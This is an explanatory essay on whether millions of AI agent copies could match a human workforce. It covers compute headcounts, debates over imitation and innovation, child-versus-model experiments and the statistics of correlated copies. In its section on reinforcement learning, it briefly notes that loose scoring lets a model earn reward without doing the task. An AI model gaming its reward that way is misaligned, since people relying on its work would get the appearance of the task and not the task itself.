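# Could many AI agents match the productivity of a large human population? Copying, diversity and the evidence on scale

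## What it means for AI agents to match a human population

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run many instances of the model at once, and each instance is a copy. Raising and educating a new worker takes two decades, while a data centre with spare chips can start another copy in moments. Some forecasters conclude that AI companies will soon have as much labour available as a whole nation, but people disagree about how much that labour would produce.

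### The country and the firm

The best-known form of the forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that the chips used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *Counting AGIs*, a long forum post about such headcounts, opens with the passage. The essay also says that the copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, a line quoted in the e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Amodei pictured a country of 50 million citizens with the knowledge of Nobel Prize winners, and expected the hardware for millions of very fast instances by about 2027.

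In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what such a workforce would be like from the inside. Firms have trouble hiring and training good people, but a firm staffed by AI would pay to train a model once and then copy it. It could have a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired programmers, or it could copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign it to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, and a central model could absorb what all the copies learned. Patel thinks this merging matters a great deal, because people can pass on what they know only by slow teaching. He also draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who links a society's inventiveness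 to how freely information spreads among many minds. Patel therefore expects a huge and perfectly connected population of AIs to come up with more ideas.

The picture is of future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel gave it only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Sceptics reply that copies of a system trained to imitate people add little to the people and organisations that already exist.

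### What copies share, and how training shapes them

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. They differ in their tools and their context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier conversation they are working from. One copy may have a folder of contracts and a legal database, while another has a code repository and a compiler. Chance also makes copies differ a little, because a model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Two copies with identical instructions can therefore produce different responses.

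Bigger differences between agents require different weights. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it further on narrower material, which strictly speaking produces a new model that can itself be copied. In his essay, Patel imagines specialised workers of this kind, "distilled" from a large model and each with deep knowledge of one job. Models that different companies have trained from scratch differ even more. A headcount of a thousand agents could therefore describe a thousand copies of one model, copies of a few dozen specialist models, or a mixture of rival companies' models.

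Imitation training means training a model to predict or reproduce what people have written or done. The developer feeds in a passage of human text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. A model that gave that token a 50% chance gets a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 1% gets about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Because the target is always something a person wrote, a model with a perfect score would predict human writing perfectly, including its errors. But to predict the writing of chemists, lawyers and poets equally well, a model has to learn more subjects than any one of them knows.

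Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a reward. The developer sets a task, the model makes many attempts, and a program, a person or another model scores each one. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. If the task is to repair software, the score can be whether the repaired program passes its tests, so nobody has to write the repair beforehand. The model can therefore find methods that no person showed it. If the scoring is loose, it can also find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Developers of current agents generally use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards, so "imitator" describes part of an agent's training and may or may not describe its limits.

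### Counting the workers

The usual way to count an AI workforce is to divide the available computing power by what one agent needs, then convert the agents' running time into human working hours. The calculation below uses public figures and covers the whole world in mid-2026.

AI chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported Epoch AI's count for the biggest sites as about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, which puts the world total near 44 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower total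 of 17.1 million, but it also reports growth of 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a gap of nine or ten months between the two counts would explain the difference.

Only some of these chips run finished models, because developers need the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's chips ran models in late 2025. If the same share applied worldwide and, generously, all of it ran agents rather than ordinary chat or image generation, about 19.5 million H100-equivalents would be available for agents.

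The number of agents per chip comes from a benchmark described in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). Artificial Analysis replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and added more agents until the replies became too slow. NVIDIA reports that each H200 chip can run 1.4 simultaneous agents using the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, when three-quarters of replies must arrive at 30 tokens a second or faster. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. At 1.4 agents per H100-equivalent, about 27 million agents could run at any moment. Each can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times the 40 hours of a full-time employee.

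44 million × 0.44 × 1.4 × 4.2 ≈ 115 million full-time workers

For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye (2026) make the same comparison in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that an agent does as much work in an hour as an employee. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second continuously produces 108,000 an hour. Epoch AI, drawing on tests by the evaluation group METR, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour. If DeepSeek's model is similar, an agent would need about an hour for the same task at the low end of that range. At the high end it would need about ten hours, which reduces the estimate of 115 million workers to about 12 million.

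Because the terms multiply, a tenfold change in any of them raises or lowers the answer tenfold. NVIDIA's newer GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents in the same test, about 41 times as many as the H200, and 24 times as many for the same electrical power. (The true gap may be smaller, since NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 set-up.) If the world fleet served ten times as many agents per unit of computing power, the total would be 1.15 billion. Varying two of the inputs therefore gives answers from 12 million to over a billion. The date matters nearly as much. According to a report collected in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that pace a tenfold change takes eleven months.

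Published estimates vary just as widely. Li and Bye estimated how many agents could run on the chips that suppliers could build from the high-bandwidth memory shipped between 2025 and 2027, since that memory is the scarce part. This hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with today's most capable models, which would supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million people. It could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would supply the working hours of 8 billion people. The choice of model alone therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of between 11 and 58. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers for OpenAI alone in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same company.

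Speed also complicates the comparison with a human population. Running more agents on the same chips raises total output but slows each agent down, so a developer can choose between many slow agents and fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying the two figures gives the equivalent of 50 million people thinking at normal speed, but a million fast minds would be good at different things than 50 million slower ones.

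A count of hours worked also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None of the models met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Output, discovery and difficulty

Saying that AI agents "match" a human population could mean that they produce as many ordinary goods and services, such as claims settled, websites repaired and parcels delivered. Epoch AI describes an argument for very fast economic growth that uses this sense. In that argument, a shortage of labour holds growth back, and AI removes the shortage because companies can double the number of chips in a year, far faster than a human population can double. Matching could also mean that agents make discoveries as fast as human researchers do,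 which is closer to what Patel hopes for from large populations. Or it could mean that they solve problems as hard as any that people have solved, as the words "geniuses" and "Nobel Prize winners" suggest. These senses differ because fifty million competent clerks would add a lot to the supply of ordinary goods and services but might not help at all with the hardest problems.

A group's throughput is how many tasks of a given difficulty it finishes in a given time. Its reach is the hardest problem it can solve at all, however long its members work. A hospital that takes on fifty more junior doctors raises its throughput because it can see more patients each day. Hiring more juniors will not enable it to transplant a heart if nobody there knows how. High reach does not imply high throughput either, since a superb transplant team may treat very few patients.

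Headcounts like the one above estimate throughput, because they add up hours. A firm's record of closed support requests is also evidence about throughput. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with roughly 10,000 agents. That result is evidence about reach, but it does not show how cheaply the same agents would handle a month of invoices. Discovery draws on both throughput, which matters most in work such as screening ten thousand compounds for a drug, and reach, which is needed to find a theory that researchers have sought for decades without success.

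More throughput sometimes brings more reach, depending largely on the kind of work. It matters whether the product is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves it fully available to everyone else. Bread is rival, so a second loaf feeds a second family. But once a baker has published a recipe, which is nonrival, another baker who works out the same recipe adds almost nothing. Ideas are nonrival in the same way, so a million copies that all arrive at the same idea have produced only one, whereas a million copies that each settle a different insurance claim have done a million units of work.

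It also matters whether a task is checkable, meaning that someone can reliably test an answer. Finding the right key on a crowded ring may take a while, but you can tell whether a key is right as soon as you try it in the lock. Work like this suits a crowd, because a thousand bad guesses waste only time and the good one is easy to recognize. Choosing a career is different, because no quick test will pick out the best of a thousand advisers' suggestions.

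Work is parallelisable if people can split it into parts, do the parts at the same time, and combine the results. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time that one needs. Ten readers who each take one chapter of a detective novel will also finish early, but they must pool what they read to work out who did it, and the person who read only chapter two may not have recognised the clue in it. *How large of an army could you make*, an early online attempt at an AI headcount, gives a more extreme example in which a billion people with one second to solve a mathematics olympiad problem would have no chance, while one person with a billion seconds, about 31 years, should solve it easily. Research lies somewhere between these extremes. The economist Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that the progress of even millions of automated researchers could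 be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined.

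## The argument that imitators add little to existing people and organisations

Trammell's doubt is about whether many agents can combine their work. Another objection would stand even if they combined it perfectly. A model that learned by imitating people knows what people have already written down, so a million copies of it might be no more inventive than a million copies of a good encyclopedia. In steps, the argument is:

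1. AI models learn from what people have recorded.
2. A system that learns by imitation passes knowledge on but does not create it.
3. People, firms and markets already pool the knowledge that exists.
4. Therefore, running more imitators adds little that is new.

This is a composite. The writers below each defend part of it, and none of them defends the whole.

### Who defends which step

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that models learn from human records and that society already has ways of pooling those records (steps 1 and 3). The paper classes large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and argues that it is a mistake to regard them as intelligent agents. In an example taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a market price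 condenses a mass of detail about production, so buyers need to know only the price. A language model condenses a mass of text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers whose ratings helped to shape the model's replies.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, also made the point with a folk tale in a 2026 talk, as reported by the John Templeton Foundation. In the tale, travellers claim they can make soup from stones, but the villagers supply the carrots, onions and chicken.

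But Farrell and his co-authors still think large models can matter. They credit advances in printing with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, although a printing press discovers nothing either. They also suggest that models with different perspectives could debate each other, and that models might find connections across human knowledge that no person has noticed. But they deny that current models can, as people do, observe a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They accept that an artificial system could innovate in principle, but in March 2025 they judged that all such systems were very far from it.

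Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, defends the claim that imitation does not create knowledge (step 2). Amodei had predicted a country of geniuses, and Wolf replied in *The Einstein AI model* that current trends would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf was a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found he could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations. He argues that great scientists are not scaled-up good students. Copernicus contradicted everything he had learned when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, whereas a model, in his view, fills in the gaps between things people already know.

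The AI researcher François Chollet defends step 3 differently. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. A smart person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little. By the same reasoning, an AI with a superhuman brain but an ordinary place in the modern world would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. In March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet added that intelligence itself has an upper limit. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepts that smart people are not quite at the limit, and that machines have other advantages such as speed and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those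 advantages from external tools.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that greater-than-human intelligences are already "all around us". Naam means organisations such as companies, which advance science in ways that no unaided individual could. Vinding himself sees human mental ability as one bottleneck among many, alongside energy, manufacturing and scientific instruments. He credits tools and institutions with most of the progress of the last 20,000 years, because they have changed enormously in that time while human brains have hardly changed. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of artefacts.

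Vinding adds that computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and storage for decades, yet world economic growth slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. This is weak evidence, as he grants, because computers took over only a few mental tasks. His view also has nothing to do with imitation, because if a shortage of energy or machinery is holding growth back, it would limit a million original thinkers just as it would a million imitators.

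### Two experiments with children

The best-known evidence that imitators cannot innovate comes from Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They define imitation as working within what is already known, and innovation as going beyond it to handle a new problem, usually through contact with the world. They looked for tasks that would separate the two and that a small child could do.

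In the tool-choice task, the participant has to reach a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The three options in that example are a ruler, which is associated with compasses but doesn't help, a round-bottomed teapot, which looks irrelevant but can be traced around, and a stove, which is useless. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object "goes best" with a compass, where the expected answer is the ruler. The children watched animations, and the models received text. Each model answered every question with the options in all six orders, because the order affected the models' answers.

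| Participant | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Blind guessing would score 33% on the innovation question. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below that, so it favoured the wrong objects, as you'd expect from a system that mostly tracks which words occur together. GPT-4's result is harder to explain with this theory. It scored 20 points below the adults but only 9.3 below the children. The paper's standard errors (3.2 points for the children and 4.3 for GPT-4) imply a standard error of about 5.3 points on the gap with the children. That gap is less than twice its standard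 error, so it could easily be chance.

The causal-discovery task uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule any one blicket sets it off, while under an "and" rule it takes a combination. Both the machine and the word are made up, so nobody can solve the task by remembering what others have said about it. Children as young as four played freely with a virtual version and worked out which objects were blickets. The researchers then described the children's tests in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked them the same sort of question. The models did not infer the right kind of rule. Two reinforcement-learning programs also struggled, even after practising on every possible rule. The paper gives no percentages for this task.

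Yiu and her co-authors wanted to know what a system can learn from text and images alone, and they said that other kinds of AI, including some that use reinforcement learning, might come closer to the way children learn. They couldn't tell whether GPT-4 outperformed the other models because it had seen images or because people had rated its answers during training. Some models also cited the researchers' earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers.

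### What later models score

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote twenty new tool-choice problems so that no model could have seen them, and made them harder by adding a second tempting but useless object. To sweep a floor without a broom, for example, the right choice is a wig. People scored 88.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.0% when the prompt asked it to consider each object in turn, a difference that was not statistically significant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.0%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 46.7% without that prompt. With nine objects instead of four, people fell to 79.1% and GPT-4o to 71.0%, a statistically significant difference.

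Some differences between people and the models remained. Most people saw that a ruler can cut a cucumber into cubes, while both OpenAI models answered that rulers aren't sharp enough and usually chose the peeler. Perhaps you have to have handled a ruler and a cucumber to know this. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, so their errors are weak evidence about the best models now. Gjerde and colleagues also object to how Yiu's group interpreted the 2023 scores, because children trailed adults by more than GPT-4 trailed children, and nobody concluded from that gap that children can't innovate.

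Progress on causal discovery came later. GX-Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that language agents reliably inferred "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that human adults have the same bias and young children do not. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues let adults and models run their own tests on a "nexiom" machine with four objects. Any subset of the four could be the active one, under either rule, which makes 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations. A test has only two outcomes, on or off, so at best it halves the list, and nobody could count on finding the right one in fewer than five tests.

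A trial counted as solved only if the participant named exactly the right objects and the right rule. Adults solved 34 of 51 "and" machines and 48 of 51 "or" machines. GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 "and" machines and all 24 "or" machines. The other five models did much worse on "and" machines, from 15 of 24 for GPT-5 mini down to 1 of 24 for one of DeepSeek's models. When GPT-5 solved an "and" machine, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the six best adults. The paper stresses that even strong models generally remain below these top performers, but those six were chosen because they had made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

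The same experiment contains some support for Gopnik's broader view. Another group of adults only watched a replay of somebody else's tests. They saw the same evidence, yet only 45% of them identified the right objects on "and" machines, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. Learning from other people's records really was worse than exploring. The models of 2023 were in the watchers' position, since they received the children's results second-hand, and this may explain part of their failure. (Only part, perhaps, because Samiei and colleagues found that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests.)

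Gopnik is a co-author of that paper. In the 2026 talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, she still described large models as "terrible" at thinking of something new. She said she would revise her view if a system could explore the external world by itself and change its beliefs based on what it found. A model has now done better than the average adult on a task with a nexiom machine in a text game. That doesn't meet her standard, but the task is close to the test her group based its case on in 2023.

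It isn't clear which part of the newer models' training produced their scores, but the argument fails for them either way. If imitation was enough, imitation can teach a system to innovate, as these tests measure it, and step 2 is wrong. If reinforcement learning made the difference, step 2 may be right about pure imitators, but the leading models are no longer pure imitators.

### Learning by trial and reward

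The clearest case of a machine going beyond human records is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Eliezer Yudkowsky cited it against Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Human skill at Go fits Chollet's picture well, because even the most talented player depends on a vast store of past games and on stronger players to learn from. The first AlphaGo also learned from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any person.

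Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, though, because a program can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. The claim that models only pass on what people know is false when answers can be checked this way. A narrower version of it still looks right. When nobody can easily and reliably score an answer, as with a business strategy or a theory of history, reinforcement learning has less feedback to use, so an agent has to rely more on what it absorbed from human writing.

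Wolf has a different defence. AlphaGo's famous "move 37" astonished professional players, but Wolf saw it as a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He said the equivalent of Einstein's work would have been to invent Go, a comparison he repeated in remarks reported by Fortune (2025). He also predicted that AI would soon write a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians had, but said this wouldn't count. Noahpinion mentions that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had gone unsolved for 87 years. By Wolf's standard, this was still an exam question because people had posed the problem, so the result doesn't contradict his view.

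This makes Wolf's position hard to refute, but it is also a large concession. He thinks that real shifts in thinking happen once or twice a year and account for most scientific progress, with the rest "mostly noise", but he offers no measurement of this. People asked many of the most valuable questions long ago, such as how to cure Alzheimer's disease or make a better battery, and it would be worth having a country of very good exam-takers try to answer them. Wolf proposes a fair test of his claim, which is to take a recent discovery that a model cannot have seen and find out whether the model starts asking the right questions.

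### Recombining what people already know

The claim that imitators create nothing also depends on what counts as creating. Yiu and her co-authors allow that imitation can yield some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They reserve "innovation" for bigger leaps, such as the teapot example. Yet Gjerde and colleagues argue that people solve such problems by recombination. A person breaks familiar objects down into properties such as round, stiff or waterproof, works out which properties the job needs, and finds them in an unlikely place, so the only thing they didn't already know is that the solution would work.

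One of Wolf's own examples of a breakthrough has the same structure. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for turning CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, into a tool for editing genes. They put a known mechanism to a new use. If that counts as creating knowledge, then recombination can create knowledge, and a system trained on text from every field has far more ideas to recombine than any scientist, who knows only a small fraction of them. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and two thousand make almost two million, so the number of untried pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas.

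Most of those pairs are worthless, and the hard part is choosing among them. Doudna and Charpentier also had to do the laboratory work. A model can suggest that a drug for one disease might treat another, but somebody has to give the drug to patients to find out. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts". That much of step 2 holds for facts about the physical world, and it would also hold for a human genius who could only read.

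### Whether organisations already pool what is known

Companies and markets do pool knowledge, but not very well. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across a large number of employees, many of whom use them without noticing. Rivals can't buy or steal this skill, and a model that learned from text doesn't have it either, which supports the view that models are limited by what people have recorded. But Smith thinks the record could grow. A refinery could fit its workers with smart glasses and its plant with sensors, and AI could then look for small improvements, try them and keep the ones that work. He offers this as a possibility and reports no trial of it.

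In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human brains combine inefficiently, since speech carries so little of what each person is thinking. If so, agents that share information better might outperform human organisations even if they know no more to begin with. However, this was only one game, and it also casts doubt on gains from numbers alone, since thousands of weaker players could not match one stronger player. Many copies of a mediocre model might do no better.

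Chollet's upper limit is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also quoted in Noahpinion, expect that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think that much of the outcome is chance and that good forecasters are already near the best possible score. In work like this, extra agents would add little, however original they were. But people are unlikely to have reached the limit at everything. Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't equally have shown that humans could never far outdo chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings.

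### Ordinary work

Suppose that models learn only from human records, that they create nothing, and that society already pools everything it knows. More imitators would then add few new ideas, but they could still add a lot of output, because most work consists of applying known ideas. The treatment for a common illness is in any medical library, where any number of people can read it, but patients still wait weeks to see a doctor because a doctor can't spend the same hour on two patients.

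Smith's first reply to Chollet in Noahpinion is that companies can keep building more AI even if it never becomes much cleverer than people. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. He argues that it hardly matters here whether the machines are smarter than their owners, just as it hardly mattered in the Industrial Revolution.

The part of the argument about imitation has no force against this reply, but Vinding's part still has force. Extra office labour is worth less when a firm is waiting for electricity, machine parts or a permit, and Smith himself observes that US productivity growth in 2026 was decent but "nothing really amazing", even with AI in daily use.

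## The statistics of copies: voting, averaging and searching

When copies work on separate tasks, their output adds up. The gain from having a thousand copies work on the same question is harder to determine. They can pool their answers by voting or averaging, or they can search, which means each copy attempts the problem and they keep whichever answer works. Pooling and searching follow different mathematics, and copies of one model gain far more from searching.

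### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of three voters is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 78%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that fourteen such voters, tossing a coin to break ties, are right 94% of the time. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority vote among 10,000 is right about 98% of the time. If *p* is below one half, a larger group is less likely to be right.

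Copies of a model probably don't vote independently like this. If they did, a company could make a mediocre model almost infallible by running it 10,000 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people easily confuse two kinds of independence. Jurors who vote in secret and never talk don't influence each other, but they may still go wrong together because they all heard the same lying witness. Similarly, copies can run on separate machines with no contact, but because they share weights, a popular myth that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

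Errors are correlated when they tend to fall on the same questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that, under a standard model of correlated votes, the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily as the correlation rises, from 3*p*² − 2*p*³ for independent voters to *p* for identical ones, where *p* is the accuracy of a single voter. With *p* = 0.7, accuracy falls from 78% to 70%, so three identical voters are no more accurate than one.

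### The effective number of agents

The cost of correlation is easiest to work out for averages. Suppose *N* agents each estimate the price of a bridge, and their errors centre on zero. Each error has variance σ², which is its average squared size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they are identical. The variance of the total error is the sum of *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

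σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

The average of *M* independent agents would have a variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would do as well as the correlated group:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. Here is what it gives for groups of different sizes:

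| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 agents are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and the last 9,900 add the equivalent of less than one independent agent. The right-hand column is plausible because Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models from seven families.

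The ceiling is 1/ρ because, when *N* is large, 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ is almost the same as *N*ρ, and the *N* cancels. You can also think of each agent's error as the sum of a part shared by the whole group, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Some private errors are too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel in the average, but the shared part remains. Cutting ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the ceiling from 10 to 20, which no number of extra copies could do.

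Matters are worse if the errors don't centre on zero. Say the model overestimates the cost of this bridge by $20 million on average. With a bias of *b*, the expected squared error of the group's average is *b*² + σ²/*M*. More copies shrink only the second term, so even with 10,000 copies the average settles around a figure $20 million too high. Someone who judged this average only by how closely the copies agreed would trust it more than a single estimate.

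The effective number of voters gives only an approximate score for a majority vote, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and a 30% chance on the other half. One copy scores 60%. A majority vote among a very large number of copies would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it would score 50%, worse than a single copy. The copies' errors have a correlation of 0.375, even though the copies never communicate, because the hard questions are hard for all of them. An unlimited number of copies would therefore count as 1/0.375, or about 2.7, independent voters. With that number, the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) would give the majority a score of about 63%.

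### Many readers of one source

Agents can also make the same mistake because they have all read the same thing. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten, even a jury of a million will be right only about 90% of the time.

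Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies this problem to AI agents. Three analysts might all predict that a firm will default on its debts, one after examining its accounts, another after seeing payment data from its banks, and the third after interviewing its suppliers. Three other analysts might write detailed and different arguments for the same prediction but get all their facts from one credit-rating report, so their three predictions rest on a single source. AI makes the second situation very easy to create, because a program can send one document to a hundred copies of an agent and then count their answers as if they came from a hundred separate sources. Bara calls the redundant reports "epistemic Sybils", after the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many users of a network.

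Bara's argument has two parts. First, if agents work only from a given source, their reports cannot together contain more information about the truth than the source does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Bara calls this limit "no-minting" because extra agents cannot create new evidence.

Second, nobody can reliably tell from the reports alone whether they are redundant. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on questions where yes and no are equally likely, and two agents both answer yes. If the second merely copied the first, the probability that the answer is yes remains 70%. If they worked independently, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. The two reports look the same in both cases, so any fixed rule for interpreting them must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one case or the other. (An 8–6 vote among fourteen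 independent advisers of this quality also gives 84.5%, because the opposing votes cancel and leave two.)

A second reading of the same source still helps, since one reader may miss what another notices. In Bara's model, the source has an error with variance σ², and each reading adds its own error with variance ν². The average of *m* readings then has variance σ² + ν²/*m*. If σ² and ν² are both 1, the variance is 2 for one reading and 1.03 for 32 readings, and it can never fall below 1. Thirty-two readings of 32 separate sources would give 0.06. The effective-number formula gives the same answer, with ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), so in this example the most that unlimited readings of one source can be worth is two readings of separate sources. Copies also tend to misread in the same way, which lowers that limit further.

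Bara tested these predictions with a small language model that read short memos about the revenue of made-up companies. He combined its estimates as though they were independent and calculated ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one report per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports, each on a different memo, they contained it 93% of the time. The model's reading errors on a given memo had a correlation of 0.72. Given this and his other measurements, Bara's formula implies that unlimited readings of one memo were worth only about 1.2 reports on separate memos. A stronger model would misread the memos less often, but it still could not correct a mistaken memo.

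The no-minting result applies only to agents that add nothing of their own to the source. Bara points out that a model's weights also hold information, so a copy asked to paraphrase a report may correct it from memory. An agent that opens a new database or phones a supplier has also found new evidence. A hundred copies that each investigate something different can therefore be far more useful than a hundred that read the same file.

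### Searching for one success

Now suppose the task is checkable, such as finding a proof that a computer can verify. The group no longer needs most of its members to be right, because a single success is enough. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, then all *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

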